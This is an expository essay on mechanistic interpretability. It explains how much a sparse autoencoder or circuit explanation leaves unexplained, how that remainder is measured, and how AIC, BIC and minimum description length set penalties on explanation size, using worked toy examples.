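# How Much an Explanation of a Neural Network May Leave Unexplained

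## What a model explanation contains and what it leaves out

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output for any input, but usually without understanding how the network produces it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by looking inside trained networks for parts that people can understand and describing how those parts combine to produce behaviour. An explanation in this sense is a simpler description that stands in for all or part of a network, so it leaves something out. Statisticians also have to decide how much to leave out when they choose between models of data. Adding terms to a model never makes its best fit worse, so choosing by fit alone would lead them to the largest model, and they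 need some other reason to stop.

### Activations, features and superposition

Networks compute in layers. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), a layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation for that token. A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because of such neurons, which are called polysemantic, researchers turned to a different unit, the feature. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to one concept, and it is usually a direction in the space of possible activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that strengthening or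 suppressing a feature should change the behaviour connected with its concept.

A layer has room for more of these directions than it has neurons. Take a layer with just two neurons, so that every activation is a point in a plane, and let it carry three features: the text is French, the text mentions a dog, the text is computer code. (The labels are invented. The geometry comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.) The three directions sit 120 degrees apart:

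- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

A text with French at strength 2 and no dogs or code gives the activation (2, 0). To read the features back, we measure how far that point lies along each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and replace the negative numbers with zero. This correctly gives French 2, dog 0 and code 0. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

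So the trick works as long as features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues quantify this in an even smaller case, where two on-or-off features share one neuron by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, the readout that sets negative values to zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

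Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It is still a hypothesis for large language models because, as Barez and colleagues point out, polysemantic neurons can also arise when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody hands over the directions, and researchers have to estimate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as two steps (with slightly different symbols):

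z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. The list *z* has one number for each dictionary entry, most of them zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that goes with that entry. The matrices and the offsets *b* and *c* come from training, which minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus a charge on the total activity in *z*. A dictionary entry is a latent. The number of latents is the dictionary size, D, and the average number active on one input is L0. (The charge falls on the sum of the values rather than on the count because a count gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Gao and colleagues avoid the issue by keeping only the *k* largest values and dropping the charge.)

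The word "latent" is deliberately cautious because each latent is only a candidate feature and may not match anything the network uses. The researcher chooses the number of latents, D, so it is not an estimate of how many features exist. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one latent as the dictionary grows. For example, one latent for investment banks and another for river banks may replace a single latent for "bank".

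Suppose an SAE trained on the two-neuron layer has learned exactly the right three directions and uses the readout described above. A French text about a dog, with French at strength 2 and dog at strength 1, produces the activation (1.5, 0.87). The readouts are 1.5 for French, 0 for dog and −1.5 for the third direction, so only the French latent is active and the SAE reconstructs the activation as (1.5, 0). The dog is missing from the explanation even though the dictionary has a correct latent for it. The missing vector, (0, 0.87), accounts for a quarter of the activation's squared length.

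A slower search over combinations of latents would have found the right answer here. Bricken and colleagues avoided such methods partly because they worried that a strong enough search would recover features the network itself cannot access. An SAE therefore misses some structure because of how it works, and may miss other structure because no sparse dictionary would capture it.

### Circuits and faithfulness

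A dictionary describes what a layer represents at one point, while a circuit describes a computation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher who proposes it, carries out one behaviour. One well-known circuit completes repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) records at each position which token came before it, and a later head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier B.

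Suppose the layer after the toy layer computes a score for the word "chien" by adding 3 for each unit of French and 2 for each unit of dog, and subtracting 5 for each unit of code. On the French text about a dog, the true score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. A circuit built from the SAE has one active latent, French at 1.5, and gives a score of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The other 3.5 comes from the missing vector (0, 0.87), which the next layer also takes as input.

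Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's behaviour when researchers run it in place of the network. The toy circuit reproduces 4.5 out of 8, or 56%, of the output. The part it leaves out was a quarter of the activation by squared length but accounts for the other 44% of the output, so measures of misfit can disagree this much on a single token. An explanation can also match the network's outputs without matching how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree too. A lookup table of past answers could be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

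### Three meanings of "unexplained"

People who call a component of a network unexplained can mean at least three things, and the toy example has all of them.

The component may be *omitted*. The SAE's reconstruction leaves out the vector (0, 0.87), and a score computed without it is 4.5. Connections that researchers prune from a circuit are also omitted. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows how large omissions can be in practice. The researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of certain blocks of the network instead of rebuilding an activation. Their largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on roughly half of a varied set of prompts, from which they had filtered out the easy cases.

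A component may also be present but *uninterpreted*. To study one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the replacement got wrong, as "error nodes" in the graph of the computation, so that the result matches the original exactly by construction. In the toy case, (0, 0.87) becomes an error node that contributes 3.5 to the score. The total is 8 again, but 3.5 of it is uninterpreted. Error nodes have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where their values come from. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on circuits made of SAE latents, in which deleting the error nodes severely disrupted the model. Latents can be just as hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found one two-valued attribute of word position spread across at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no discernible theme.

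Researchers can omit less from an explanation by including more parts they haven't interpreted, and vice versa. Adding error nodes turns omissions into uninterpreted parts, and pruning does the reverse. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose 20% of the behaviour explained, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

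Finally, a component may be *assumed*, meaning that the explanation includes it in readable form but does not account for why it is so. The same graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mostly through the attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

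Free parameters are assumed components too. The toy circuit has weights of 3, 2 and −5, and listing them as three separate facts doesn't explain why they add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so the weights of any score that the next layer computes linearly from this activation must also sum to zero. Given this geometric fact, any two of the weights determine the third. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of network behaviour, proposes counting such unexplained coincidences. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an explanation scores worse the more often it "just 'work[s] out' for no apparent reason".

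### Misfit plus a charge for size

An explanation can shrink its remainder by growing, so choosing one is a problem of model selection. One way to state it is to choose the explanation E that minimises

misfit(E) + λ × size(E).

Here λ is the penalty, the minimum improvement in fit that justifies adding one more component. AIC, BIC and minimum description length are three established ways to set it. The alternative is to fix a tolerance, the largest acceptable misfit, and choose the smallest explanation that stays within it.

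Suppose that every token in the toy layer carries exactly one feature at strength 2, and that half the tokens are French, 40% mention a dog and 10% are code. Misfit is the average squared length of the missing vector, and size is the number of latents.

| Latents kept | Misfit | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| French | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
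| French, dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| French, dog, code | 0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

On the same data, a penalty of 0.1 selects all three latents, a penalty of 1 selects two, and a penalty of 3 selects none.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) start from the penalised sum, interpreting the misfit term as the amount of correction the explanation needs to match the network. They then argue for using a tolerance instead. They reason that a statistician with noisy data cannot know how much of it a model ought to fit, whereas an interpretability researcher has the exact network and can treat the two terms separately. That seems right, but the user still has to specify the tolerance. In the table, any tolerance from 0.4 up to just under 2 selects the same two latents as any penalty between 0.4 and 1.6. The tolerance is still an arbitrary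 number, but it is arguably easier to defend than the penalty because it depends on how much error is acceptable for the intended use.

With no penalty for size, the chosen explanation may be very large, and with too heavy a penalty, it may be empty. An empty explanation has minimal size but conveys nothing. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component. ARC's equivalent is the proof that a network is at least 0% accurate.

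At the other end is the full copy, which has no misfit. Anyone with the weights already has this copy, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, the puzzle of the field is that complete knowledge of the weights has not brought understanding. An SAE can also amount to a copy. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input would reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would have no interesting structure. The usual training penalty does not rule out this dictionary, because it applies to activity and not to D, and the dictionary's L0 is 1, the lowest useful value.

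Counting components is not quite enough either. The toy layer's own two neurons reproduce it perfectly and are fewer than the three latents, but the latents are preferable because each one means something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about compression, noting that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals and background.

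### Stating the remainder

Every explanation between the two extremes has a remainder. Honest reporting includes both the remainder's size and the kind of thing in it, because size alone can mislead. The two-latent dictionary in the table misses 10% of the total squared length because it misses everything on code tokens and nothing on French and dog tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, warns more generally that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. The remainder is larger for circuits in real models. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and add that the parts outside the circuit may handle edge cases.

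Someone reporting honestly on the French text about a dog would say roughly that one readable latent supplies 4.5 of the 8 points, and that the other 3.5 pass through an error term nobody has interpreted. They would add that the weight of 3 on French is copied from the network, with no explanation of its value.

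## Measuring the unexplained remainder

Researchers have two main ways to measure what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained. They compare the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, or they run the network on the reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts.

### Variance unexplained

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction, x̄ the average activation and E an average over tokens. The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation every time. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than the constant guess.

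In the toy layer, half the tokens have activation (2, 0), 40% have (−1, 1.73) and 10% have (−1, −1.73). The average activation is (0.5, 0.52), and the mean squared distance from it is 3.48. The dictionary with latents for French and dog but none for code has a mean squared error of 0.4, so its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.4 / 3.48, or 11.5%.

FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which need not match how much the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe two experiments in which the two differed. Braun and colleagues found that the highest-variance direction at one site had no effect on behaviour after the first token position, yet an ordinary SAE had devoted 593 latents to it, compared with two in an SAE trained to preserve the network's output. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, chosen for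 its influence on the words the model later produces, and a remainder. The small component held 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. To test an SAE, researchers feed x̂ to the rest of the network in place of x and measure the new loss. They usually rescale the result:

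loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original).

Here L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activation with either zeros or its average. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction and reaches 12.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 9.5/10, or 95%. If using the average instead gives a loss of 6.0, the same SAE scores 3.5/4, or 88%. Researchers use both conventions, so a score is hard to interpret unless the baseline is reported with it.

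The 95% figure also overstates the reconstruction's quality. Replacing activations in the middle of a network with zeros severely damages its predictions, so even a mediocre reconstruction recovers most of the lost performance. In the example, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token still falls from 14% to 8%. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, prefers to estimate the compute needed to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. He guesses that for most SAEs this is 1–10% of the original training compute, or less. The best result he knew of was 10%, for a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. These conversions are rough because they depend on extrapolated scaling curves.

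Bushnaq also objects that, for any score based on outputs, the same change in output can mean far more destroyed structure in a stronger model. He argues that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions a lot, while GPT-4 might still get the most common tokens roughly right with only 5% of its circuits left. This is a conjecture, since nobody has counted circuits in this way. But it is plausible if many of a strong model's circuits matter only on unusual text, and equal scores on a small and a large model would then not imply equal unexplained remainders.

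### How one direction can hide the rest

FVU can be even more misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. But outside one dominant direction, the same SAEs fail to explain 33.0% of the remaining variance.

That direction is the first principal component, the one along which activations vary most. It dominates because of massive activations, which are extremely large values that many networks produce in a few coordinates at a few token positions. If we call the variance outside this direction 1 unit, the variance along it in Qwen is about 889 units. The two percentages then fit together as follows:

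1. The SAE reconstructs the 889 units almost perfectly, because errors there would cost it the most in training.
2. It misses 0.33 of the 1 unit outside.
3. FVU divides this 0.33 by all 890 units, which gives 0.04%, so the SAE explains 99.96%.

By the same arithmetic, an SAE that captured nothing outside the dominant direction would still explain 99.89%. In general, if the dominant direction has a share w of the variance,

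FVU = w × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everything else).

When the first term is close to zero, the reported FVU understates the error everywhere else by a factor of 1/(1 − w).

The dominant direction has a function, since networks use massive activations to attract attention to particular tokens. But one number per token is enough to describe it, and getting that number right is no evidence of how well the rest of the dictionary works.

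How much this affects published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the data. The error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the reported FVU in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection from Google, and 98.8 times in Qwen Scope. However, Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan removed them from the test data too, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The problem also occurs in the vision network DINOv2, where an SAE with an FVU of 0.013 had an FVU of 0.343 outside the dominant direction.

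Delisle and Tan correct for the dominant direction by subtracting it before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by 33.9% on Qwen but by only 0.8–4.9% on the other models they tested, so most of the missing variance is not a side effect of massive activations. Their standard SAEs, with 64 active latents per token, failed to explain 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs on only 5 million tokens, compared with 500 million per dictionary in two other studies that Shi and colleagues list, so SAEs trained on more data may well miss less.

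### What the missing variance consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They took public SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models and ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through them. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, the error falls with dictionary size D as a power law plus a constant:

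FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317).

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary would ever get below 18.6%.

To divide up the remainder, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the SAE's error vector from the original activation. They called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. They concluded that the shrinking part of the remainder, which must lie within the linear error, consists of absent features that a larger dictionary would learn. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. Together with the fitted curve, this implies roughly the following shares:

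| Part of the remainder | As the dictionary grows | Share of activation variance |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | shrinks towards zero | 12% |
| Other linear error | stays | 3% |
| Nonlinear error | stays | 16% |

The accuracy of these shares depends on the extrapolation behind them. Across all the dictionaries, the regression's R² for the error vector ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for wider dictionaries. The size of the error on a given token was easier to predict (R² of 70–95%). Large and small SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

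Shi and colleagues point out that the R² for the error vector is an average over coordinates, not a share of total variance, and that the constant comes from a fitted curve and is not a proven limit. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller remainder, and less of it was linearly predictable. This suggests that much of the linear error in a general-purpose SAE comes from spreading its latents over too many subjects. Massive activations probably don't make the remainder in the Gemma results look much smaller than it is, because Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction in the original Gemma Scope collection is typically within about 5% of the total FVU.

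Even the variance an SAE explains may be explained by the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, using SAEs with 3,200 latents. A widely used type, BatchTopK, explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The related TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting, according to Shi and colleagues. But when some features were much more common than others, every type of SAE found mainly the common ones. An SAE can therefore have a fairly low FVU and still miss nearly all the rare features.

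### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw for single prompts, the remainder appears as error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, notes that these corrections are specific to one input, so the corrected model matches the original only on that input.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to the nodes that influence the output most. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output along paths with no error nodes.

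Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from readable sources and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if every path has two steps, and 0.51 if every path has three.

On an 18-layer model, graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to many later layers at once, had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the others. Raising each completeness score to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. So the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score seems to come mostly from shorter paths, and hardly at all from smaller errors at each step.

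Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may skip steps that the network takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contains a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents repeatedly strengthen each other, but the cross-layer graph does not. If the network really works this way, the cross-layer graph is the less accurate account despite its better score.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. But its transcoders explain only 70–80% of the variance, while Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder on the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5%. Graph scores and variance explained measure different things, and one cannot be converted into the other.

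Averages also hide the prompts where the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. They could not trace the refusal to its origin because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Shi and colleagues summarise, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

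A graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each input. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent that recognised that point and produced its answer, although the network treats the point like any other. This shortcut gives the right output on the training data, so no measure of misfit on that data would expose it.

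### Latents without a working description

Some of the unexplained material sits inside the explanation, in latents that nobody can describe. The usual test for this uses language models. One model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict which of M new texts will activate the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as

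(1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m],

the share of texts for which the prediction ŷ matches the actual result y. If half the texts activate the latent, random guessing scores about 0.5. The judging models seem reliable enough: in *C²R* (2026), the judge matched human annotators 97.3% of the time.

The share of latents that pass depends heavily on which ones researchers count. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B but could test only 2,061. The others either fired too rarely to yield 15 examples in 2 million tokens or often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the examples. A total of 1,347 latents scored at least 0.9, which is 65% of those tested but 13% of those sampled. Most of the rest were not tested, so it is unknown whether they would pass.

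A description can also be too broad even when it predicts well on the usual test. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activate each latent. Of the 1,347 high-scoring latents, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges found the texts that failed to activate a latent almost as similar to the originals as genuine examples were. Someone who relied on a "harmful requests" latent to detect such requests could therefore miss many of them. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow.

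Another test needs no description of the latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model is given several texts that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the idea to a model that predicts protein structure. Guessing among five options is right 20% of the time, and accuracy was significantly higher than that for 61 of 141 latents at the 5% level. About seven would pass by chance alone. The study itself uses a stricter threshold of at least 50% accuracy.

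High scores also need to be compared with a control. In an experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, researchers froze part of an SAE at its random starting values, or barely let it move, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on the description test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a good score does not show that training found the network's own features. An average over all latents may also fail to reflect how well the most important ones are described. On Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that descriptions of the 100 most important latents predicted their activity barely better than chance in one test (0.55, where 0.5 is chance). Removing the dominant direction before training raised this score to 0.73.

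### Noise or structure

If the remainder were random noise, leaving it out would be fairly harmless. The success of linear regression at predicting SAE errors is weaker evidence against the remainder being noise than it seems. Noise that the SAE fails to reconstruct is still part of the activation, so a regression on the activation may be able to recover it.

A better test is whether a dictionary can compress the remainder, with real noise as a control. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions as their GPT-2 activations. According to the fitted power laws, doubling the dictionary's size reduces the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on activations. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of an existing SAE's error. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear part and 41% in the nonlinear part, and the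 latents for the linear part were somewhat easier to describe. Both parts therefore seem to have some structure, but an SAE can also reconstruct some noise, so the 41% still needs to be compared with a noise control.

Researchers can also test whether the error affects the network more than a random change of the same size would. Gurnee found that it does, which suggested that SAEs miss something the network depends on. But Engels and colleagues recount that the difference disappeared in later studies, which replaced the random change with a step from one real activation towards another. This is a fairer control because it more closely resembles the changes the network normally encounters.

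The nonlinear part is the hardest to classify. Engels and colleagues suspect that it consists largely of mistakes introduced by the SAE itself. In their test on artificial activations with known features, noise added to the SAE's output did show up mainly as nonlinear error. But a better search for which latents to activate reduced the total error slightly and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the mistakes can't come only from choosing the wrong latents. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network also predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so at least a little of it seems to reflect computation in the network.

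## Three penalties on size: AIC, BIC and minimum description length

Whether to double a dictionary that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained depends on the penalty for added size. Statisticians have studied how to set this penalty since the 1970s and have three standard methods: the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and minimum description length (MDL).

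In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions with k adjustable numbers, its parameters. A straight-line model, for example, has a slope, an intercept and an amount of noise. To fit a model to n observations, a statistician finds the parameter values that make those observations most probable. The probability they then have is the maximum likelihood, L, and its natural logarithm, ln L, measures the fit. AIC and BIC both combine this fit with a charge for k:

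AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The model with the lowest score wins. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and three candidate models, each of which contains the smaller ones as special cases. (The last column uses a simple approximation to the description length, which the discussion of MDL below explains.)

| Parameters | ln L | AIC | BIC | Description length, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
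| 3 | −1400 | 2806 | 2821 | 2035 |
| 5 | −1396 | 2802 | 2827 | 2039 |
| 10 | −1390 | 2800 | 2849 | 2055 |

AIC selects the largest model, while BIC and MDL select the smallest, because they penalize parameters differently. An extra parameter improves AIC if it raises ln L by more than 1. To improve BIC, it must raise ln L by more than half of ln n, which is 3.45 here. Going from three parameters to five raises ln L by 2 per parameter, and going from five to ten raises it by 1.2 per parameter. Both steps therefore improve AIC but worsen BIC.

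### AIC: correcting an optimistic fit

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike started from the fact that ln L exaggerates how well a fitted model will predict new data, because the same observations are used both to fit the parameters and to test them. To see by how much in the simplest case, suppose the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ, and the model's only parameter is the mean, estimated by the sample average x̄.

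1. On the data in hand, x̄ fits better than the true mean does. Its advantage in log-likelihood is n(x̄ − μ)²/2. Since (x̄ − μ)² is 1/n on average, the advantage averages ½.
2. On n new observations, x̄ fits worse than the true mean, because it is slightly off. The expected shortfall is also n(x̄ − μ)²/2, which again averages ½.

So ln L is too high by 1 in total. Each further parameter adds about 1 to this excess when n is large, so ln L − k estimates the log-likelihood on new data. AIC is this estimate multiplied by −2. For the three models in the table, ln L − k is −1403, −1401 and −1400. The ten-parameter model scores only 1 unit higher than the five-parameter model over 1,000 new observations, which is less than the chance variation in the estimate.

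AIC is designed for prediction and does not require any candidate model to be true. Akaike was looking for the candidate closest to the distribution that produced the data, as Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) explain in *Model Selection Techniques*. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using the model's distribution in place of the real one. They also report that, under certain conditions, AIC becomes equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation for large n. That method omits one observation at a time, fits the model to the rest and scores its prediction of the missing one. AIC approximates the result without refitting the model n times.

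The penalty of 1 per parameter is an approximation. It can be inaccurate if the model is badly wrong, and a variant by Takeuchi allows for this, but statisticians rarely use it because it is hard to compute. The penalty is also too small when there are few observations, so a corrected version, AICc, adds 2(k + 1)(k + 2)/(n − k − 2) to the score. For the ten-parameter model, this correction is 0.27 with 1,000 observations, too little to change the ranking, but it would be 14.7 with 30.

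### BIC: the probability of a model

Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 from a Bayesian comparison of models. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each parameter value was before the data arrived. Instead of taking the model's best fit, a Bayesian averages its fit over all parameter values, weighted by the prior π:

marginal likelihood = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ.

If all the models were equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable afterwards.

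Averaging penalises large models without any explicit charge for size. Take a single parameter that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. A sample of 1,000 observations typically narrows it down to a range about 1/√1000, or 0.03, wide. Values outside this range fit badly and add almost nothing to the average, so the average is only about 0.03 times the maximum. On the log scale that is a loss of 3.45, the price of a parameter under BIC. With k parameters the well-fitting region has a volume of about n^(−k/2), so

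ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ ln L − (k/2) ln n.

Multiplying by −2 gives BIC. The approximation drops terms that do not grow with n, including the one that depends on the prior. These terms are negligible in very large samples but can matter at n = 1,000. For example, spreading a parameter's prior over ten times the range lowers the log marginal likelihood by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, about two-thirds of BIC's penalty for that parameter on the same scale.

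BIC scores convert into odds. If the three models in the table started out equally probable, the three-parameter model is now about 18 times as probable as the five-parameter model and 1.4 million times as probable as the ten-parameter model. These are odds of being the true model, so they are hard to interpret unless one of the candidates is true.

BIC can reject parameters for which there is fairly good evidence. If the two extra parameters in the five-parameter model were useless, they would raise ln L by 4 or more only about 2% of the time, so they would pass a conventional significance test. With more data, BIC might accept them too, because a real advantage in fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty per parameter grows only with ln n. If the ten-parameter model's lead of 10 units is entirely real, it would grow to about 100 units with 10,000 observations, or 14 per extra parameter.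 The penalty would rise only to 4.6 per parameter, so BIC would select the ten-parameter model as well.

### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. It treats model selection as a problem of compressing data, on the grounds that any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it with a sender who has to transmit the data to a receiver. In the original version, the two-part code, the sender first describes a particular distribution H and then describes the data D with its help. The best H is the one that minimises

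L(H) + L(D | H),

where both lengths are in bits. (Here L( ) stands for a length, not a likelihood.) An efficient code gives an outcome of probability p a length of −log₂ p bits, so the second part is short when H fits well. Whatever H fails to predict goes into the second part, which means that the remainder is part of the message and adds to its length.

Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses with 200 heads. Sending them one by one takes 1,000 bits. A code built for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time uses 2.32 bits for each head and 0.32 for each tail, a total of 722 bits. But the sender must first tell the receiver to use 20%, and has to decide how precisely to state it:

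- The exact number of heads, from 0 to 1,000, takes about 10 bits.
- Rounding the proportion to steps of 1/√1000, about 0.03, leaves some 32 possible values and takes 5 bits. The rounding error makes the second part at most about 1 bit longer.
- Steps four times as wide save another 2 bits, but can make the second part about 20 bits longer.

The best step is therefore about 1/√n, and stating a parameter to that precision takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. Finer detail would be wasted, because chance alone moves the estimate by about 1/√n. For k parameters the whole message takes about

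−log₂ L + (k/2) log₂ n bits,

which is BIC divided by 2 ln 2. (For continuous data there is also a term for the precision of the measurements, which is the same for every model.) To a first approximation MDL and BIC must therefore agree, and the last column of the table is just BIC in different units. In the table, parameters take up 15 of the 2,035 bits for the smallest model and 50 of the 2,055 bits for the largest.

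Rissanen reached this formula without assuming that any of the models was true. He wanted to find as much regularity in the data as possible, and he regarded noise as whatever a given model could not compress. Grünwald says that MDL should still find a true model if there is one, but he treats this as a check on the method, not its purpose.

One can also derive the MDL penalty from prediction, which helps to explain why it is larger than AIC's. Suppose a statistician predicts the observations one at a time, refitting the model after each. After i observations, errors in the k estimated parameters lower the log-likelihood of the next observation by about k/(2i). Over all n observations, these losses add up to roughly (k/2) ln n. The MDL penalty therefore includes all the losses that occur while the model is still learning its parameters, whereas AIC's reflects only how well the model predicts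 after it has been fitted to all n observations.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

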